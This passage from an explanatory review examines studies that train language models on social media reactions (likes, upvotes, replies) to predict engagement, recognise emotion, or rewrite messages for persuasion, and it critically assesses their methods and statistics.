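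*Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) traces this use of labels to CTRL, a 2019 model whose developers put codes, such as the website a text came from, in front of each document. *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) is the most direct test of quality labels in pretraining. The researchers pretrained small models, with 124 million parameters, on 3.32 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). In one experiment, they used a classifier to score each sentence for offensiveness and put a "good" or "bad" marker in front of it based on its score. They then asked the finished model for "good" text.

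The model's output had an average offensiveness score of 0.0011, about 92% lower than the 0.0141 after ordinary pretraining. The markers did little harm to its performance on other language tasks. They also worked at least as well as ordinary pretraining followed by fine-tuning on the same kind of feedback. Korbak and colleagues argue that a model can learn useful things from bad text if it also learns to tell that text apart from the rest, whereas filtering discards that text.

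It is unclear how well this would work with likes. The markers in these experiments came from automatic checks for offensive language, personal information and badly formatted code, which are all visible in the text. Like counts also depend on who posted and when, so a "good" marker based on them might mostly teach a model to write like famous accounts. Korbak and colleagues also graded the output with the same classifier that assigned the markers, so the model could have learned some of that classifier's mistakes.

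Later studies have used labels mainly to make training faster. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) reports that models learned faster when each page's web address came before its text. Fan and colleagues got a similar gain by putting a score for how educational the page was before the text, but only when the scores were precise. With scores to one decimal place, a model reached the same test results after 60 billion tokens as an ordinary model did after 100 billion. Scores rounded to whole numbers made no noticeable difference before the text, though they helped somewhat after it. If popularity labels also need to be precise, StarCoder's five groups may be too broad to teach a model much. Fan and colleagues tested the models' knowledge and reasoning, but not how people reacted to their writing.

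StarCoder and the other models in these studies come from projects that published their methods. Xing and colleagues note that the makeup of modern training corpora is often proprietary, so it is hard to estimate even how much social media text they contain. Meta and xAI both train language models and have access to a social platform's records. Either company could add the number of likes on each post to its pretraining text, and outsiders could not tell.

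### The "brain rot" experiment

Xing and colleagues tested how popular posts affect a model trained on them without labels. They built two sets of English tweets, each with 1.22 million tokens. The first contained tweets of under about 30 tokens with a popularity count above 500. The control set contained tweets of more than 100 tokens with a popularity of zero.

The researchers continued pretraining four existing models on one set or the other, for three passes. They then briefly trained each model to follow instructions, because the tweets had damaged that ability. They gave the original models the same instruction training to keep the comparison fair.

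The tests covered several abilities. One used grade-school science questions, with the model told to reason step by step. Another gave the model harmful requests, and GPT-4o rated how risky its answers were. For personality, the model read descriptions of situations and chose among possible responses, some of which counted toward traits such as psychopathy. Each cell below gives the score before training, then after the long unpopular tweets, then after the short popular ones:

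| Model | Science questions (% correct) | Risk on harmful requests | Psychopathy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 77.2 / 72.1 / 57.2 | 61.4 / 68.0 / 88.8 | 2.2 / 39.7 / 75.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 88.1 / 88.0 / 83.5 | 37.8 / 43.2 / 44.4 | 0.5 / 0.3 / 1.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 43.3 / 38.1 / 31.4 | 67.0 / 71.2 / 88.0 | 9.5 / 4.4 / 12.2 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 89.9 / 90.3 / 86.4 | 23.2 / 39.0 / 46.4 | 21.5 / 0.8 / 2.1 |

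The science result is the most consistent. All four models scored 4 to 15 percentage points lower after training on the short popular tweets than after training on the control tweets. Llama 3 8B's accuracy also fell as the share of popular tweets in the mix rose, from 72.1% with none to 69.3% with half and 57.2% with only popular tweets. The safety result varies more, with a large increase in risk for two models and almost none for Qwen 2.5 7B.

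The psychopathy result is much weaker than it looks. Only Llama 3 8B had a large increase, and about half of it (37.5 of 73.5 points) also appeared after training on the control tweets, which had no likes. The score also did not rise steadily with the share of popular tweets. It was 39.7 with none, 29.4 with half and 74.1 with 80%. Training on either set of tweets lowered Qwen 3 4B's score.

### Length, popularity and retraining

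The main comparison mixes two differences, because the popular tweets were also much shorter. Xing and colleagues therefore ran each comparison separately on Llama 3 8B. The figures below are the changes in score from the control set to the other set:

| Test | Short vs. long | Popular vs. unpopular | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions | -10.0 | -16.6 | -14.9 |
| Finding and using information in long texts | -16.9 | -13.7 | -18.7 |
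| Risk on harmful requests | +28.6 | +6.4 | +20.8 |

Popularity mattered more than length for reasoning, but much less for safety. Popularity therefore has some effect of its own, but this comparison doesn't hold the author or topic fixed. The short popular tweets were also angrier and more negative than the controls, so the effect may have come from their tone.

Retraining a finished model on any text caused some of the damage. After Llama 3 8B was trained on the same amount of ordinary web text, its science score fell from 77.2% to 66.6% and its risk score rose from 61.4 to 75.2. Both changes are about half as large as those from the short popular tweets. Its score on long texts fell only slightly, from 93.9 to 90.3, compared with a fall to 71.0 after the short popular tweets.

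Training on a random sample of tweets lowered the long-text score to 76.4. Fewer than 3% of the tweets in the researchers' collection had a popularity above 500, and about half were short. Most of the loss on long texts therefore seems to come from training on tweets in general rather than on viral ones in particular.

This may happen partly because tweets rarely show anyone working through a problem, so the model learns to go straight to an answer. After training on the short popular tweets, 74.8% of Llama 3 8B's wrong answers on the science questions came with no reasoning, compared with 29.8% after training on tweets chosen only for being short. After six rounds in which GPT-4o-mini pointed out the faults in its reasoning, the model skipped steps about as rarely as it originally had. More training in following instructions also helped, but even 50,000 examples left its science score 17.3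 points below the original.

The size of the effect also depends on how much training changes the model. The researchers repeated the experiment at a tenth of the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the model's parameters. On the harder science questions, this time without step-by-step reasoning, Llama 3 8B scored 46.3% after training on the short popular tweets, compared with 41.6% at the usual rate and 47.5% originally. Lowering the rate is only a partial remedy, because the model also learned less from the tweets.

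All of these models had finished their original pretraining before they were trained on the tweets. Xing and colleagues say they did not try to imitate pretraining from scratch, where tweets would be mixed with far more other text. Their results apply best to a company that updates an existing model with a batch of recent social media posts.

### No measure of persuasion

The experiment did not measure whether people changed their minds after reading the models' messages. The closest measure to persuasion was the score for Machiavellianism, a willingness to manipulate others for one's own ends. Llama 3 8B scored 17.8 before training, 23.7 after training on the control tweets and 33.0 after training on the short popular ones. But both Qwen 2.5 models scored lower after training on the popular tweets than on the controls.

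Even a consistent increase in these scores would be weak evidence of persuasive effect, because they come from multiple-choice answers. A model can choose the manipulative option every time and still write messages that convince nobody. The loss of reasoning is equally hard to interpret, because it might make a model worse at arguing over a long conversation without making its slogans less effective.

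No independent team appears to have repeated the experiment. It would be more useful for this question to train models on matched pairs of tweets and then test the models' messages on people.

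## Predicting how people will react

Predicting reactions is the easiest skill that reaction data could teach. Researchers often train models to do this on pairs of messages that competed for the same readers, which removes many of the problems with raw reaction counts. The original example for conversation is DialogRPT, a Microsoft model that predicts which of two Reddit comments will get more feedback. Gao, Zhang and colleagues trained it on 133 million pairs of comments (*Dialogue Response Ranking Training with Large-Scale Human Feedback Data*, 2020).

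### Comparing two comments

About 88 million of the pairs contain two real comments that received different amounts of feedback. The rest combine a real comment with a random or machine-written one, and are used to train a separate model to judge whether a reply sounds human.

Both comments in a feedback pair reply to the same parent comment and appeared within an hour of each other. The amounts of feedback must also differ by more than a set threshold, which removes near-ties. A comment with more downvotes than upvotes can only be the lower-ranked comment in a pair.

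The model reads the conversation and one comment and produces a single score, h. The scores of two comments give the probability that the first gets more feedback:

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(h₁ − h₂))

If the first comment scores 1.2 and the second 0.4, the difference is 0.8 and P is 69%. Scores of 5.2 and 4.4 would give the same P, because only the difference matters. The model doesn't have to predict how many upvotes a comment will get, a number that would depend heavily on the size of the forum.

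Training adjusts the scores to reduce a pairwise loss, −ln(the probability the model gave to the actual winner). The loss is 0.37 if the first comment won and 1.17 if the second did. If the second won, training raises its score and lowers the first's, pushing both more than twice as hard as it would if the first had won. The same loss works for any comparison, including which of two messages changed more minds.

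DialogRPT has about 355 million parameters and started from a chatbot trained on 147 million Reddit conversations. Gao and colleagues trained it on comments from 2011 and 2012 and tested it on pairs from 2013. The table shows how often each method picked the comment with more feedback, where guessing would be right 50% of the time:

| Method | Direct replies | Longest chain of replies | Net upvotes |
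|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 51.3% | 50.8% | 48.8% |
| Comment length | 59.5% | 54.3% | 53.1% |
| Bag of words | 59.6% | 58.4% | 57.1% |
| DialogRPT | 75.2% | 69.5% | 68.3% |

Perplexity measures how improbable a comment is under a language model, given the conversation so far. It predicted which comments would be popular no better than guessing, so estimating how typical a reply is does not suffice to predict its popularity. The bag-of-words method ignores word order and averages the past success of each word. Comments containing "why" or "anyone" tended to get more replies, and those containing "lol" or "awesome" tended to get fewer.

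DialogRPT would probably do worse on randomly chosen pairs, because the test leaves out near-ties. The one-hour limit also removes only part of the effect of timing, since Gao and colleagues found that earlier comments get more feedback, and an hour is a long time in a busy thread.

### Replies and upvotes are different targets

The number of direct replies a comment gets has a correlation of 0.86 with the length of the longest conversation below it, but only 0.35 with the comment's net upvotes. One likely reason for the lower figure is that people who agree with a comment can upvote it and have nothing to add.

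Gao and colleagues illustrate the difference with possible answers to the comment "I love NLP!", where NLP is natural language processing. DialogRPT gave them these scores, converted to a scale from 0 to 1:

| Answer | Direct replies | Longest chain | Net upvotes |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Me too!" | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.17 |
| "Can you tell me how it works?" | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| "Here's a free textbook (URL) in case anyone needs it." | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.61 |

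The answer with the question scores highest for replies, and the answer with the textbook scores highest for upvotes. A system that sent the top-scoring answer would therefore ask a question if its developer had chosen to count replies, and offer help if its developer had chosen to count upvotes.

Models also predict a type of feedback less accurately when they were trained on a different type. The model trained on upvotes picked the comment with more direct replies 65.9% of the time, compared with 76.4% for the model trained on direct replies. The upvote model's accuracy in predicting the longest reply chain was 60.2%, barely better than the bag-of-words method. The model trained on direct replies picked the comment with more upvotes 60.1% of the time, compared with 68.3% for the upvote model.

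Both counts are imperfect measures of what people prefer. Gao and colleagues asked judges which reply they would rather send or receive in each of 1,000 machine-written pairs, then looked for the mix of DialogRPT's three scores that best matched the judges' choices. Upvotes got a weight of 1.0, the longest chain 0.48 and direct replies −0.50, so a higher predicted number of direct replies lowered a comment's ranking when the other two scores were equal. The weights may be unstable because the two reply measures overlap so much. The best mix agreed with the judges only 62.9% of the time. Adding the score for sounding human raised this to 79.2%.

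"Engagement" covers several prediction targets. In *Benchmarking Multi-Modal Graph-based Social Media Popularity Prediction*, Sahu, Qi and colleagues (2026) distinguish six, including how many people join a discussion and whether it spreads in many short branches or a few long ones. A claim that a model has learned to predict engagement means little unless its developer specifies which kind.

### Forecasting what a reader will feel

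Likes and replies reveal emotion only indirectly. In *Measuring the Effect of Influential Messages on Varying Personas*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2023) tried to predict the emotion in a particular person's reply to the news. They collected 13,357 replies to CNN Breaking News headlines on Twitter, along with each replier's profile and earlier tweets. A model had to use the headline and this background to predict whether the reply would be positive, negative or neutral, how intense it would be on a scale from 0 to 3, and what it would say.

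BART, the best of three fine-tuned models, predicted the sentiment correctly 67.9% of the time, compared with 43.4% for always choosing the most common answer. Its intensity predictions had a correlation of 0.62 with the correct values. When the researchers withheld the person's earlier tweets, the figures fell to 59.0% and 0.49. Withholding only the profile made much less difference. Much of the forecast therefore came from the person's habits, such as often tweeting angrily, rather than from the headline.

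Another model labeled the emotions in the training replies, and crowd workers labeled those in the test replies. Both sets of labels describe what people wrote, which may differ from what they felt. The data also excludes readers who were upset but did not reply.

Later systems have built on this approach. One, in *From Individuals to Crowds* (2025), uses GPT-4 to write a description of each user from relevant old posts, predicts each user's response, and combines the responses into a forecast of public sentiment. Predicting the wording of a single reply remains very hard. In *Towards Simulating Social Media Users with LLMs* (2026), fine-tuning helped 8-billion-parameter models predict English replies, but their output still had little in common with what users actually wrote. The paper attributes this partly to outside events that influenced users but that the models had no information about.

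Hu and Collier (2025), in *iNews*, avoided the problem of silent readers by asking 291 people in the UK how news posts on Facebook made them feel. About five people rated each of 2,899 posts, and one of the questions asked for their arousal on a scale from 1 to 7. Differences between posts explained only 13.1% of the variation in arousal ratings. Also accounting for who gave the rating raised this to 31.7%. The remaining variation includes a person's particular reaction to a particular post, their mood at the time, and careless answers.

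A model that sees only the post can therefore explain at most about 13% of the variation in individual ratings, no matter how capable it is. Forecasting the average of many readers is much easier, because their differences partly cancel out. If those differences are independent, the post's share of the variation in the average rating of n readers is:

0.131 / (0.131 + 0.869/n)

This comes to 13% for one reader, 60% for ten and 94% for a hundred. A company predicting how a large audience will feel on average has a far easier task than a chatbot predicting how one user will feel.

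This helps explain why predictions sometimes correlate very highly with average ratings. In one set of images tested in *Visual Affect Analysis* (2026), GPT-4.1's predictions correlated with viewers' average ratings at 0.96 for fear and 0.95 for disgust, but only 0.57 for awe and 0.59 for excitement.

Changes in feeling over the course of a text are harder to predict. For *LitArc-Bench*, Su, Wei and colleagues (2026) collected ratings from 81 adults at seven points in 39 Chinese-language literary excerpts. They looked at moments when readers' feelings moved by at least half a point against the usual trend for that part of a text. Models that had not seen the rest of the excerpt correctly predicted whether feelings became more or less pleasant 69–76% of the time. For arousal and the sense of being in control, they were right 53–68% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Berger and Milkman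 linked arousal to sharing, so models may be weakest at predicting a feeling that matters a lot for engagement.

### Learning emotion from comments

Training on reactions may also help a model learn to recognize emotion in general. Singh, Baths and Shah (2024), in *Teaching Human Behavior Improves Content Understanding Abilities of VLMs*, tested this with LLaMA-VID, a language model that can also process images and video. They created Behavior-LLaVA by training LLaMA-VID to predict the likes or views and the top comments of 730,000 images and videos from Reddit and YouTube. They also trained a control model on the same images and videos, with descriptions of the content but no reactions.

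The table shows how often each model named the right emotion in four tests, without any training on those tests:

| Test | Original model | Control without reactions | Behavior-LLaVA |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAER (video) | 27.2% | 27.3% | 51.0% |
| Ekman-6 (video) | 37.3% | 37.7% | 49.3% |
| Abstract (images) | 43.2% | 43.0% | 64.2% |
| EmoSet (images) | 45.2% | 44.4% | 50.4% |

The control barely improved on the original model, so the gain came from the reactions and not from training on more pictures. This comparison is stronger evidence than most studies of reaction data provide, but the study did not test a version trained on shuffled reactions. It is therefore unclear whether the comments helped because they were paired with the right video or just because they added emotional language.

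Likes and views contributed much less than comments. On EmoSet, training on likes and views alone raised accuracy by 1.9 percentage points, compared with 4.4 points for comments alone and 5.2 points for all the data. A comment such as "I cried at the end" is much more specific about the viewer's emotion than a like is.

Training on reaction data helped less when ordinary labeled data was available. After fine-tuning on CAER's own examples, the control scored 76.1% and Behavior-LLaVA 79.3%. GPT-4V, a larger general-purpose model, scored 79.2% on EmoSet without special training, far above Behavior-LLaVA's 50.4%. After fine-tuning on EmoSet, Behavior-LLaVA scored 83.2%. Reaction data therefore seems to be an easily obtained substitute for emotion labels, and may add little to a model that already recognizes emotions well.

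Training on reactions also helped the model identify persuasion strategies in video advertisements. After fine-tuning, Behavior-LLaVA identified 65.0% of them correctly, compared with 58.3% for the control. The study did not test whether the model could write persuasive material.

### With and without training examples

General-purpose models have often done poorly when researchers simply asked them to predict reactions. Qiu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Simulate Social Media Engagement?*, gave models popular tweets about COVID-19 vaccines and asked whether a given user had retweeted the tweet, quoted it with a comment, or written a separate tweet on the same subject. The three answers were equally common, so guessing would be right a third of the time:

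| Model | Tweet only | With user profile | With profile and past reactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 33.8% | 42.2% | 28.8% |
| o1-mini | 33.2% | 52.8% | 44.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 35.4% | 53.2% | 33.7% |

Given only the tweet, the models performed at or near chance. Information about the user helped a lot, as Sun and colleagues also found for emotion. BERT, a much smaller and older language model, reached 57.1% after fine-tuning on labeled examples that included user information. The three larger models are now long outdated, and newer ones may have closed this gap. The test included only people who had reacted, which made it easier in one respect than forecasting on a real platform, where most people scroll past without reacting.

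Adding past reactions to the prompt made predictions worse, mainly for users with only one or two examples. Accuracy for o1-mini and DeepSeek-R1 rose steadily with more examples. Hu and Collier found a similar pattern with Gemini 1.5 Pro, which predicted a reader's exact arousal rating 36.4% of the time when given a text description of each post and a profile of the reader. Adding four of the reader's earlier ratings lowered its accuracy, but adding 32 raised it to 44.4%. Models may give too much weight to a handful of examples.

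Fine-tuned forecasters can reach higher accuracy when the task is easier. In *HotComment*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained BERT to recognize popular comments on Chinese news and video sites, and it was right 82.6% of the time. Popular comments were those among the 15 most liked on their page that also passed a minimum number of likes, while unpopular ones had ten likes or fewer. The comments in between, which include most of the hard cases, were left out. The researchers built the forecaster to score comments written by language models, and did not test whether those models could forecast popularity themselves.

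Sahu and colleagues compared language models with other forecasting methods on discussions from Bluesky and Reddit. Each method used the first few minutes or hours of a discussion to predict how it would develop. Language models given only instructions made the worst predictions. Fine-tuning them did not always work better than including a few examples in the prompt.

Randomized headline tests measure more cleanly whether a model can judge wording. *LOLA* (2024) used Upworthy's tests. GPT-4 picked the headline with the highest click rate 37.9% of the time without examples and 38–40% of the time with them. A test could have more than two headlines, so these figures can't be compared with the 50% baseline for pairs. The researchers also fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, but no language model they tried was as accurate as testing the headlines on real readers.

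Developers may want to replace those readers with simulated ones. Roytburg and Ippolito (2026), in *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations*, built small social networks in which every user was a language model with an assigned personality. In networks with four different models, the model behind an account explained 31.7% of the variation in comments per post, and the personality explained 5.6%. Posts by one model, gpt-oss-20b, usually attracted the most comments whatever personality it had. Simulated readers may therefore respond to a style that the people they simulate would ignore.

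### Luck, exposure and timing

Some of these forecasters' errors are unavoidable, because the same content can succeed or fail by chance. Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts (2006) demonstrated this in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*. More than 14,000 people visited a website where they could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some visitors saw only the songs. Others entered one of eight separate "worlds", where they also saw how many earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song.

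Songs that did well among visitors who saw no download counts rarely failed completely in the eight worlds, and the least liked songs rarely became hits. Results for the other songs varied widely between worlds. Watts later gave the example of a song that ranked 26th without counts, but first in one world and 40th in another. Nobody could have predicted both results by listening to the song. Small early differences in downloads grew because they influenced later visitors.

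Gao and colleagues point to similar evidence from Reddit, where posts of about the same quality can get very different numbers of upvotes. In *Exploring Limits to Prediction in Complex Social Systems* (2016), Travis Martin, Jake Hofman and colleagues tried to predict how far tweets would spread. Their best models used detailed information on the author, the content and the author's past success, but still explained less than half of the variation.

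The identical tweets that Tan and colleagues collected give a rough idea of how much retweet counts depend on circumstances. If two copies of the same tweet are equally likely to succeed, the correlation between their retweet counts is the largest share of the variation that any forecast could explain. For popular authors' tweets posted close together, the correlation was 0.853, so about 15% of the variation was due to chance. For the other pairs it was 0.305, so about 70% was due to chance and to changes between the two posts. Even in the first group, most of the remaining 85% is not due to wording, because it includes the large differences between authors' audiences.

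Randomized tests remove the effects of exposure and timing but not of chance. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (2026) describes the full Upworthy archive of 32,487 experiments. In the part that Robertson and colleagues analyzed, each headline had about 3,500 views on average. If two headlines get 3,500 views each and have true click rates of 1.7% and 1.5%, the better one will get fewer clicks about a quarter of the time. A judge who always picked the better headline would therefore agree with the click counts on about 75% of such pairs, and would score no better than DialogRPT.

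A model can therefore have low accuracy and still have learned a lot about wording. If one version of a message beats another 60% of the time, even the best possible forecaster is right only 60% of the time. A model can still learn which version is better if it sees enough pairs, because luck averages out. Even a small advantage would help a developer who uses the model to choose among thousands of messages.

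The effects of exposure and timing, by contrast, may not cancel out. Suppose questions tend to appear early in Reddit threads, and early comments get more replies because more people see them. A model trained on those threads will overestimate how much asking a question increases replies, and training it on another hundred million pairs collected the same way will make it more confident in that error.

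## Training on pairs of tweets with different like counts

Researchers at Adobe, which sells marketing software, led two papers that trained models on likes and tested how well the models could predict likes and write posts. The later paper comes closest to a direct test of whether reaction data makes a model more persuasive, but it measures persuasion by likes, which are estimated by a language model.

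### Likes and replays as training text

In the earlier paper, Khandelwal and colleagues connected Vicuna, an open model with 13 billion parameters, to software that processes images and video. They fine-tuned the model on YouTube videos and company tweets, together with people's reactions to them, and called the result a Large Content and Behavior Model.

They wrote out each video as a list of scenes. Every scene has a replay value from 0 to 100, which compares how often viewers replayed it with how often they replayed the most popular part of the video. An Adobe tutorial looks like this in shortened form:

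| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Scene 1 | Speech: "Welcome to a quick tutorial". Picture: a desktop interface. Replays: 60 |
| Scene 2 | Speech: "on using Premiere Pro to edit". Picture: a computer interface with a white horse. Replays: 53 |
| Whole video | Adobe's channel, 100,000 subscribers, 346,000 views, likes equal to 2.3% of views |

The researchers then hid part of the record and trained the model to fill it in. The model had to predict hidden replay values from the content, and hidden speech from the reactions and the surrounding scenes.

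The table compares the trained model with Vicuna and with GPT-3.5, a much larger OpenAI model that saw at most a few examples. All figures are percentages of correct answers:

| Test | Vicuna | Trained model | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay values of a few hidden scenes | – | 64.8 | 25.4 |
| Replay values with all of them hidden | – | 17.2 | 13.5 |
| High or low likes on later tweets | – | 74.3 | 58.8 |
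| Missing speech, from 25 options | 19.3 | 48.7 | 35.0 |
| Sentiment of a video's comments | 65.7 | 72.7 | 61.6 |
| Topic of a video advertisement | 11.8 | 42.2 | 51.6 |
| Emotion of an advertisement, in broad groups | 68.1 | 58.8 | 79.7 |
| Persuasion strategy of an advertisement | 26.6 | 32.8 | 35.0 |

The trained model learned much less about which scenes people replay than the first row suggests. If neighboring scenes have similar replay values, a model can estimate a hidden value from the ones around it. With every value hidden, the trained model was right 17.2% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

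GPT-3.5 still did better than the trained model on all the tests of what an advertisement contains. On emotion, the trained model did worse than even Vicuna. It learned from likes, views and replays, whereas Behavior-LLaVA, the model from the previous section that improved at recognizing emotion, learned mostly from comments.

GPT-3.5 also predicted better than the trained model on an outside collection of videos. The task was to predict likes as a share of likes and dislikes combined. GPT-3.5's average squared error was 0.03, compared with 0.14 for the trained model. Khandelwal and colleagues call this result surprising.

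Training on one kind of reaction seemed to help a model predict another. One model was trained on YouTube videos and then on 1,000 examples of how often groups of customers clicked on marketing emails. When tested on other groups, it explained 64% of the variation in click rates, compared with 55% for a model trained on 350,000 email examples but no YouTube videos. When the emails were also new, the gap was smaller, at 54% versus 50%.

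To test writing, the researchers gave the model an account, a date, a description of an image and a level of likes. They then measured how many words its tweet shared with the one the company had posted. For later tweets, the trained model scored 70.0 and GPT-3.5 scored 57.7. This measure rewards imitation of the company, so a close copy of a tweet that got few likes still scores high.

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the likes, because only the trained model had been exposed to thousands of company posts in the test's format. Training on the same posts without the likes might have improved it almost as much.

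### How the researchers paired the tweets

Singh and colleagues continued this work with pairs of tweets. They coined the word "transsuasion" for rewriting a message so that it gets a better response while the sender, audience, time and channel stay the same. Their set of tests is called PersuasionBench. In a companion contest, PersuasionArena, messages by different models compete.

The researchers began with about 180 million tweets from company accounts (another part of the paper gives 168 million). Removing replies left 79 million, and then removing tweets from before 2015 left 46 million. They also dropped tweets with fewer than five words or fewer than four likes, accounts that shared news links in more than 20% of their tweets, and accounts that posted very rarely or more than ten times a day. This left 3.9 million tweets from 2,245 accounts.

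They built 1.57 million pairs from these tweets. Both tweets in a pair generally came from the same account within 45 days, had similar content according to an automatic measure, and differed widely in likes. A tweet could appear in up to 20 pairs.

The paper prints several examples, and they vary in quality:

| Account | Weaker tweet | Stronger tweet | Days apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dell Technologies India | Products for remote work (8 likes) | Products for secure remote work (362 likes) | 1 |
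| Environmental Defense Fund | Scott Pruitt denies climate change (18 likes) | Scott Pruitt props up coal (179 likes) | 14 |
| Greenpeace New Zealand | A win on plastic bags (14 likes) | A win on seabed mining (356 likes) | 18 |
| Radeon Pro | One graphics card (9 likes) | A different graphics card (304 likes) | 43 |

The Dell pair is close to what the method needs. The Greenpeace tweets celebrate two different victories, and people may have cared more about the second. The Radeon tweets advertise different products. A model trained on pairs like the last two can learn which news or products are popular without learning anything about wording.

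Images may also explain some of the gap in likes, because the largest group, with about 701,000 pairs, allows an image with either tweet or both. The researchers had GPT-4o compare the facts in a sample of pairs, and it found a confident match in 88.3% of them.

Singh and colleagues checked whether the time of posting mattered. The hour and day of the week explained 11% of the variation in likes before filtering and 1.3% afterward. This doesn't support their conclusion that the quality of the content is the main driver of engagement, because the other 98.7% also includes the effects of news events, luck and the number of people who saw each tweet. Their data includes total likes but not views, and none of the filters they describe removes tweets that a company paid to promote.

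Tan and colleagues found that even identical tweets often drew different numbers of retweets unless the author had a large audience and posted both within 12 hours of each other. Allowing up to 45 days between paired tweets leaves far more room for such differences.

### Picking the better-liked tweet

The researchers fine-tuned Vicuna on tasks built from 3 million tweets. The model learned to predict whether a tweet would get a low, medium or high number of likes, and to write a tweet for a given level. It also learned to pick the more-liked tweet of a pair and to rewrite the less-liked tweet as the more-liked one. The researchers trained another version without the two pair tasks.

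The table shows how often each model picked the better-liked tweet. Vicuna saw five examples first and GPT-4o saw ten:

| Model | Random test pairs | New companies | Later tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 50.1% | 50.9% | 50.7% |
| GPT-4o | 62.1% | 61.9% | 59.7% |
| Trained without pairs | 77.9% | 76.1% | 77.5% |
| Trained with pairs | 80.9% | 77.3% | 78.2% |

This is strong evidence that a model can learn to predict likes from like counts. The model also predicted likes for companies it had never seen, so it had not just memorized which accounts are popular. Most of this skill came from ordinary labeled tweets, and the pairs added only 1 to 3 points. The test left out pairs with similar like counts, so accuracy on everyday drafts would probably be lower.

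In a preprint from October 2024, Singh and colleagues trained a control copy of the model with the labels reversed, so that the less-liked tweet in each pair counted as the better one. This copy was right on 38% of correctly labeled test pairs, compared with about 80% for the normally trained model, so the labels mattered a great deal for prediction.

The reversed copy did not fall all the way to 20%, which would have mirrored the normal result. Singh and colleagues attribute this to pretraining, which may already have taught the model something about what people like. The experiment covers only prediction, and neither version of the paper reports a model that learned to write from reversed, shuffled or missing like counts.

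### The marketers' budgets

Singh and colleagues also tested whether professional marketers can predict which advertisements will do well. A large company gave them data on more than 1,000 advertisements, which had cost over $10 million in a year. They treated each advertisement's budget as a sign of the marketers' confidence in it, and compared the budgets with results such as clicks and cost per purchase.

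Every correlation in the paper's table is significant by the usual standard, although the main text reports no significant correlation. The correlations are small, from 0.039 to 0.207, but the p-values (the probability of getting a correlation at least this strong by chance if there is no real link) are tiny, and one is about 3 in 10⁶¹.

The two statements are partly compatible, because a very large dataset can make a tiny correlation statistically significant, and even the strongest one here explains only about 4% of the variation. But 1,000 advertisements are far too few to produce these p-values. With that many, a correlation of 0.076 would have a p-value of about 0.02. Two of the published values imply roughly 47,000 data points, so the researchers may have counted each advertisement many times, perhaps once a day. Repeated counts of the same advertisement are not independent, which would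 make the p-values too small.

An advertisement's budget is a poor measure of marketers' confidence in it, because a company may also spend more when the product matters more or the audience is larger. Budgets hardly correlated even with the number of times people saw the advertisements, which is largely what the money buys. These figures are therefore weak evidence of how well marketers can judge a message.

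### Rewriting weak tweets

For the writing contest, each model rewrote the weaker tweet of a pair to improve it. One of the tweets, from Greenpeace, began "These stunning timelapse photos may just convince you about climate change." The trained model changed this to "WATCH. But do not WAIT." and added a hashtag. The new version is more urgent but no longer mentions the photos.

No readers voted in this contest. A judge model compared two tweets at a time and picked the one it expected to do better. The researchers turned the results into Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. The difference between two ratings, d, gives the probability that the higher-rated writer wins:

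P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

The main ratings were:

| Writer | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Company's better-liked tweet | 1357 |
| Vicuna trained with pairs | 1293 |
| GPT-4o | 1251 |
| GPT-4 | 1213 |
| Vicuna trained without pairs | 1195 |
| Smaller model (7 billion parameters) trained with pairs | 1099 |
| GPT-3.5 | 1092 |
| Company's weaker tweet, unchanged | 979 |
| Vicuna without this training | 877 |

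The trained model was 42 points ahead of GPT-4o, so it would win about 56% of their contests. That lead is narrow but notable for a model with 13 billion parameters. The trained model would beat the original Vicuna about 92% of the time.

The second figure is too large an estimate of how much the like counts helped. Vicuna's rewrites scored about 100 points below the weak tweets they were meant to improve, so it was bad at writing company tweets in general. Fine-tuning on millions of company tweets would probably have helped even without the like counts.

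A closer comparison is with the version trained on like counts but not on rewriting pairs, which scored 1195, below GPT-4o. Adding the pairs raised the rating by 98 points, enough for the model to win 64% of contests against the version trained without them. That gain could come from learning what makes a tweet popular or from practice at rewriting. Training another copy to rewrite the same pairs in randomly chosen directions would have distinguished between these explanations.

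The companies' better-liked tweets still beat the trained model, with an expected win rate of 59%. The paper's abstract states that GPT-4o "loses only 36% times" to the best human persuader, but the ratings imply that it would lose about 65% of the time, and the paper's introduction gives the human side a 64% chance of winning. The "best human" is whoever wrote the better-liked tweet in each pair.

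Singh and colleagues argue that laws that single out AI models by the computation used to train them, such as the EU's AI Act, could miss small models trained to persuade. The result partly supports this, if the judge's ratings are accurate. But size still mattered a lot, since the same training gave the 7-billion-parameter model a rating 194 points lower, barely above GPT-3.5.

### A judge trained on the same likes

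The judge, which the researchers call the Oracle, was another copy of Vicuna. They trained it on the same tweets and like counts as the contestant, and also on the test set, so it had seen how many likes the companies' tweets in the contest received.

The shared training matters more than access to the test set, though it is a less obvious problem. Suppose tweets opening with a word in capital letters often coincided with big product launches. Both models could learn that capitals bring likes. The contestant would then open its tweets that way and the judge would score them higher, even if readers didn't care. GPT-4o would score lower because it hadn't learned the same mistaken pattern.

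It would not take many such cases to produce the result. If a shared mistake decided 12% of the contests in the trained model's favor and the model won half of the rest, it would win 12% + 44% = 56% overall, which is its expected win rate against GPT-4o. There is no evidence that this happened, but the results can't rule it out.

The judge picked the better-liked tweet in only 82.3% of random test pairs, even though it had trained on the answers. The contestant reached 80.9% without seeing them, so the judge was only slightly more accurate than the model it was judging. The judge's accuracy on real tweets also may not carry over to tweets written by language models.

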